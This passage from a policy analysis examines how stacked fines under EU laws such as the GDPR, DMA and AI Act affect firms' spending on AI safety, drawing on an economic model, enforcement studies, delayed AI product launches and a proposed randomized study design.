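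If *β* is 1, doubling *b* raises safety training by 41% and cuts accidents by 29%. Halving accidents would require quadrupling *b*. Fines are only part of *b*. If they make up a fifth of it and lost reputation the rest, doubling the fines raises safety training by only about 10%.

A subsidy that halves the price of safety data has the same effect on training as doubling *b*. The subsidy raises the firms' profits, whereas doubling *b* lowers them, but taxpayers have to pay for the subsidy. If the developer has already done so much training that the agencies add none, a subsidy makes a difference only if it goes to the developer.

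Auditing the developer can improve safety less than it appears to, because the agencies can respond by doing less safety training themselves. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of safety training and the developer's own training is worth 40, so each agency adds 60. If an audit makes the developer raise its share to 70, each agency cuts back to 30, and the chatbots are no safer. The audit can still save money, because the developer trains the model once for everybody. The chatbots become safer only if the audit requires more than 100 units, or if the agencies' own products must meet a higher standard.

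Competition between agencies can both encourage and discourage investment in safety. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, which encourages it to invest. With five agencies selling moderately similar services (a value of 0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1, and *β* again at 1), each does about 53% more safety training than would maximise the industry's combined profit. But each agency sells less when it has more rivals, so it gains less from lower costs. Going from two agencies to five cuts each one's safety training by about 17%.

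An extension makes the developer liable for accidents as well. If the law only divides the existing liability between the developer and the agencies, investment doesn't change, because the developer raises its fees to cover its share. Additional liability raises investment if more training would reduce the payments. If the firms have to pay however much they train, it shrinks their business, which gives them less reason to invest.

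When fines stack, a second fine adds to the incentive to spend on safety if firms can avoid it through better training. If it follows every accident regardless of training, it works more like a tax on using AI.

Tsoy's model, however, assumes a single regulator that enforces the rules perfectly. It therefore leaves out separate chances of being fined, set-off between fines and the possibility that one authority learns from another's case. In the model, firms can't hide failures or satisfy the regulator with documents alone, so their only responses are real risk reduction and withdrawal. The model also leaves out catastrophes and assumes that access to the language model doesn't let one firm drive out its competitors. Tsoy derives the results from equations and doesn't test them on data from real companies.

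### What firms did when penalties rose

Research on other corporate offences suggests that fines work best alongside regular inspections. *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016) combined 80 estimates from 58 studies of corporate crime. Punitive sanctions alone had mixed results. Regular inspections combined with advice or education did better, and combining several kinds of intervention had the strongest effect. Khanna's *Politics and Corporate Crime Legislation* also reports that earlier studies found little sign that corporate criminal liability adds much deterrence beyond civil liability.

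Fines can still have a large effect when firms believe more will follow. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Shimshack and Ward (2005) found that one additional fine for water pollution at American pulp and paper mills reduced violations across a state by about two-thirds in the following year. Almost all of the reduction came from the regulator's tougher reputation, which also affected mills that had not been fined. Sanctions without a fine had no detectable effect. An AI regulator may find it harder to build such a reputation, because unfairness in how AI scores CVs is harder to measure than water pollution.

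Research on GDPR fines has looked at share prices, which don't show what a firm changed. *The Impact of GDPR Infringement Fines on the Market Value of Firms* (Ford, Al-Nemrat and colleagues, 2021) found that a fined firm's shares lost about 1% on average, relative to the market, within three days of the announcement. For most firms, this drop in market value was far larger than the fine. The loss gives managers a reason to avoid fines, but they could do so by protecting data better, improving their paperwork or hiring better lawyers.

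Other studies measure behaviour, but they examine the effect of the whole GDPR, which brought new duties as well as larger fines. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked more than 27,000 websites and the outside technology companies they used for purposes such as advertising. In the week after the GDPR took effect in May 2018, websites used 15% fewer of these companies for visitors in the EU. The overall drop had disappeared by the end of the year, but it lasted in advertising, the area regulators watched most closely. This fits the idea that firms respond to the enforcement they expect, although the study can't separate the effect of the fines from that of the duties.

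Some websites seem to have paid to look compliant without complying. In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR*, Nouwens, Liccardi and colleagues (2020) examined 680 consent pop-ups on popular British websites. Only 11.8% met the minimum requirements that the researchers derived from European law. A count of privacy spending would still include what the other websites paid for their pop-ups.

*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) provides the best-known evidence of withdrawal. They followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. The GDPR led to the removal of about a third of the available apps, and the number of new apps fell by half in the following months. Using a model of the app market, they estimated that the law would eventually reduce the apps' benefit to users by about a third, not counting any gain in privacy.

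Those figures predate the AI Act, the DSA and the DMA, and they describe small apps more than large AI systems. They also reflect the cost of following the GDPR and the fear of breaking it, not the effect of fines alone. Firms may react similarly to the AI Act, but the study can't show how much of that reaction a second fine would cause.

### AI products that arrived late

Several large companies have delayed AI products in the EU, usually citing a particular duty or a regulator's request.

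| Product | Reason for the delay | What happened in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot, 2023 | Ireland's data protection regulator wanted to see an impact assessment | Launched in July, about a month late |
| Meta AI, 2024 | The same regulator had asked Meta to postpone training on public posts | Launched in March 2025 without image generation |
| Apple Intelligence, 2024 | Apple cited uncertainty about the DMA | Reached iPhones about five months after the United States |
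| Siri AI, 2026 | Apple objected to giving rival assistants access under the DMA | Still unavailable on iPhones and iPads |

A delay can produce a safer product. Google gave users more information and control over their data before it launched Bard in the EU. Simmons & Simmons' *DPC 2024 Annual Report* describes another case, in which a provider voluntarily paused plans to train language models on users' public posts after the Irish regulator intervened.

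The Irish Data Protection Commission (DPC) does much of its work on AI before products launch and without issuing fines. It discussed about 180 AI products and services with companies between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. The DPC's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes these talks as voluntary and separate from formal inquiries, which may make companies more willing to reveal problems. In an award entry, the DPC (2025) said this approach ensures that AI products have safeguards before they reach the EU market, but nobody has compared these products with similar ones that it never discussed.

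The Siri AI dispute shows how hard it can be to tell why a company holds back a product. Apple announced the assistant in June 2026 and said it would not be available on iPhones and iPads in the EU. ABC News' *Apple and Brussels blame each other for delaying European Union rollout* (2026) reports that Apple complained that the Commission's reading of the DMA would give any virtual assistant direct access to users' data without essential protections. Apple said the Commission had rejected its plan to introduce access gradually over 18 months. A Commission spokesman replied that Apple had only asked for an 18-month exemption, and that nothing in the DMA prevented the launch.

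In *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27*, Apple promised the same assistant to EU users of its Mac computers and Vision Pro headset. The Commission has designated the iPhone and iPad operating systems under the DMA, but not those of the Mac or Vision Pro, whereas the GDPR and the AI Act don't depend on that designation. This suggests that the DMA's access duty caused the delay, not the combined size of fines under several laws.

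Apple may also be using the delay to put pressure on the Commission. *Siri AI noch mindestens fünf Monate nicht in Europa* (van Genabith, 2026) reports that the Bloomberg journalist Mark Gurman holds this view. In October, Gurman thought the wait would last at least another five months or so, which would mean a launch in March 2027 at the earliest. If he is right about Apple's motive, the delay reflects Apple's negotiating position more than its fear of a fine.

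### How to measure the effect of stacking

No known study measures how stacked penalties affect spending on AI safety. Nobody appears to have been fined under the AI Act yet, so researchers could only study how firms prepare for fines. Firms also spend on safety for other reasons. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count 12 companies that published or updated plans in 2025 for managing the risks of their most capable models, but the Commission could not fine developers of such models until August 2026. Researchers who simply compared spending before and after that date might mistake work that was already under way for an effect of the fines.

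A better study would change the total penalty while keeping the duties and the number of inspections the same. A country's data protection and market surveillance authorities could agree to deduct the full amount of one authority's fine from the other's. They could apply this policy to a randomly chosen half of the companies that sell hiring software in the first year, and extend it to the rest in the second. Researchers would compare the two groups' spending on safety during the first year.

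The researchers would need a separate measure for each response:

- To measure real risk, they could send every tool pairs of CVs that differ only in a mention of a disability, and compare the scores.
- To measure paperwork, experts could grade each company's risk assessments without knowing which group it was in.
- To measure concealment, they could check how many of the biases that their own tests uncovered the companies had reported.
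- To measure withdrawal, they could count the tools that left the market or arrived late.

If companies facing stacked fines wrote better assessments but their tools treated disabled applicants no better, the second fine would have improved only the paperwork. If their tools improved but the companies reported fewer of the biases they found, the second fine would have made the tools safer while also encouraging concealment.

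Such a study would need many companies. If 40% of tools marked down disabled applicants under one policy and 30% under the other, researchers would need about 360 tools in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Companies might also object that authorities were treating them unequally, even for a year. If so, researchers could wait for a Court of Justice ruling that barred a second fine for breaching a particular duty, then compare how companies handled that duty and similar ones before and after the ruling. Neither approach would work well for the most capable AI models, because only a handful of companies build them.
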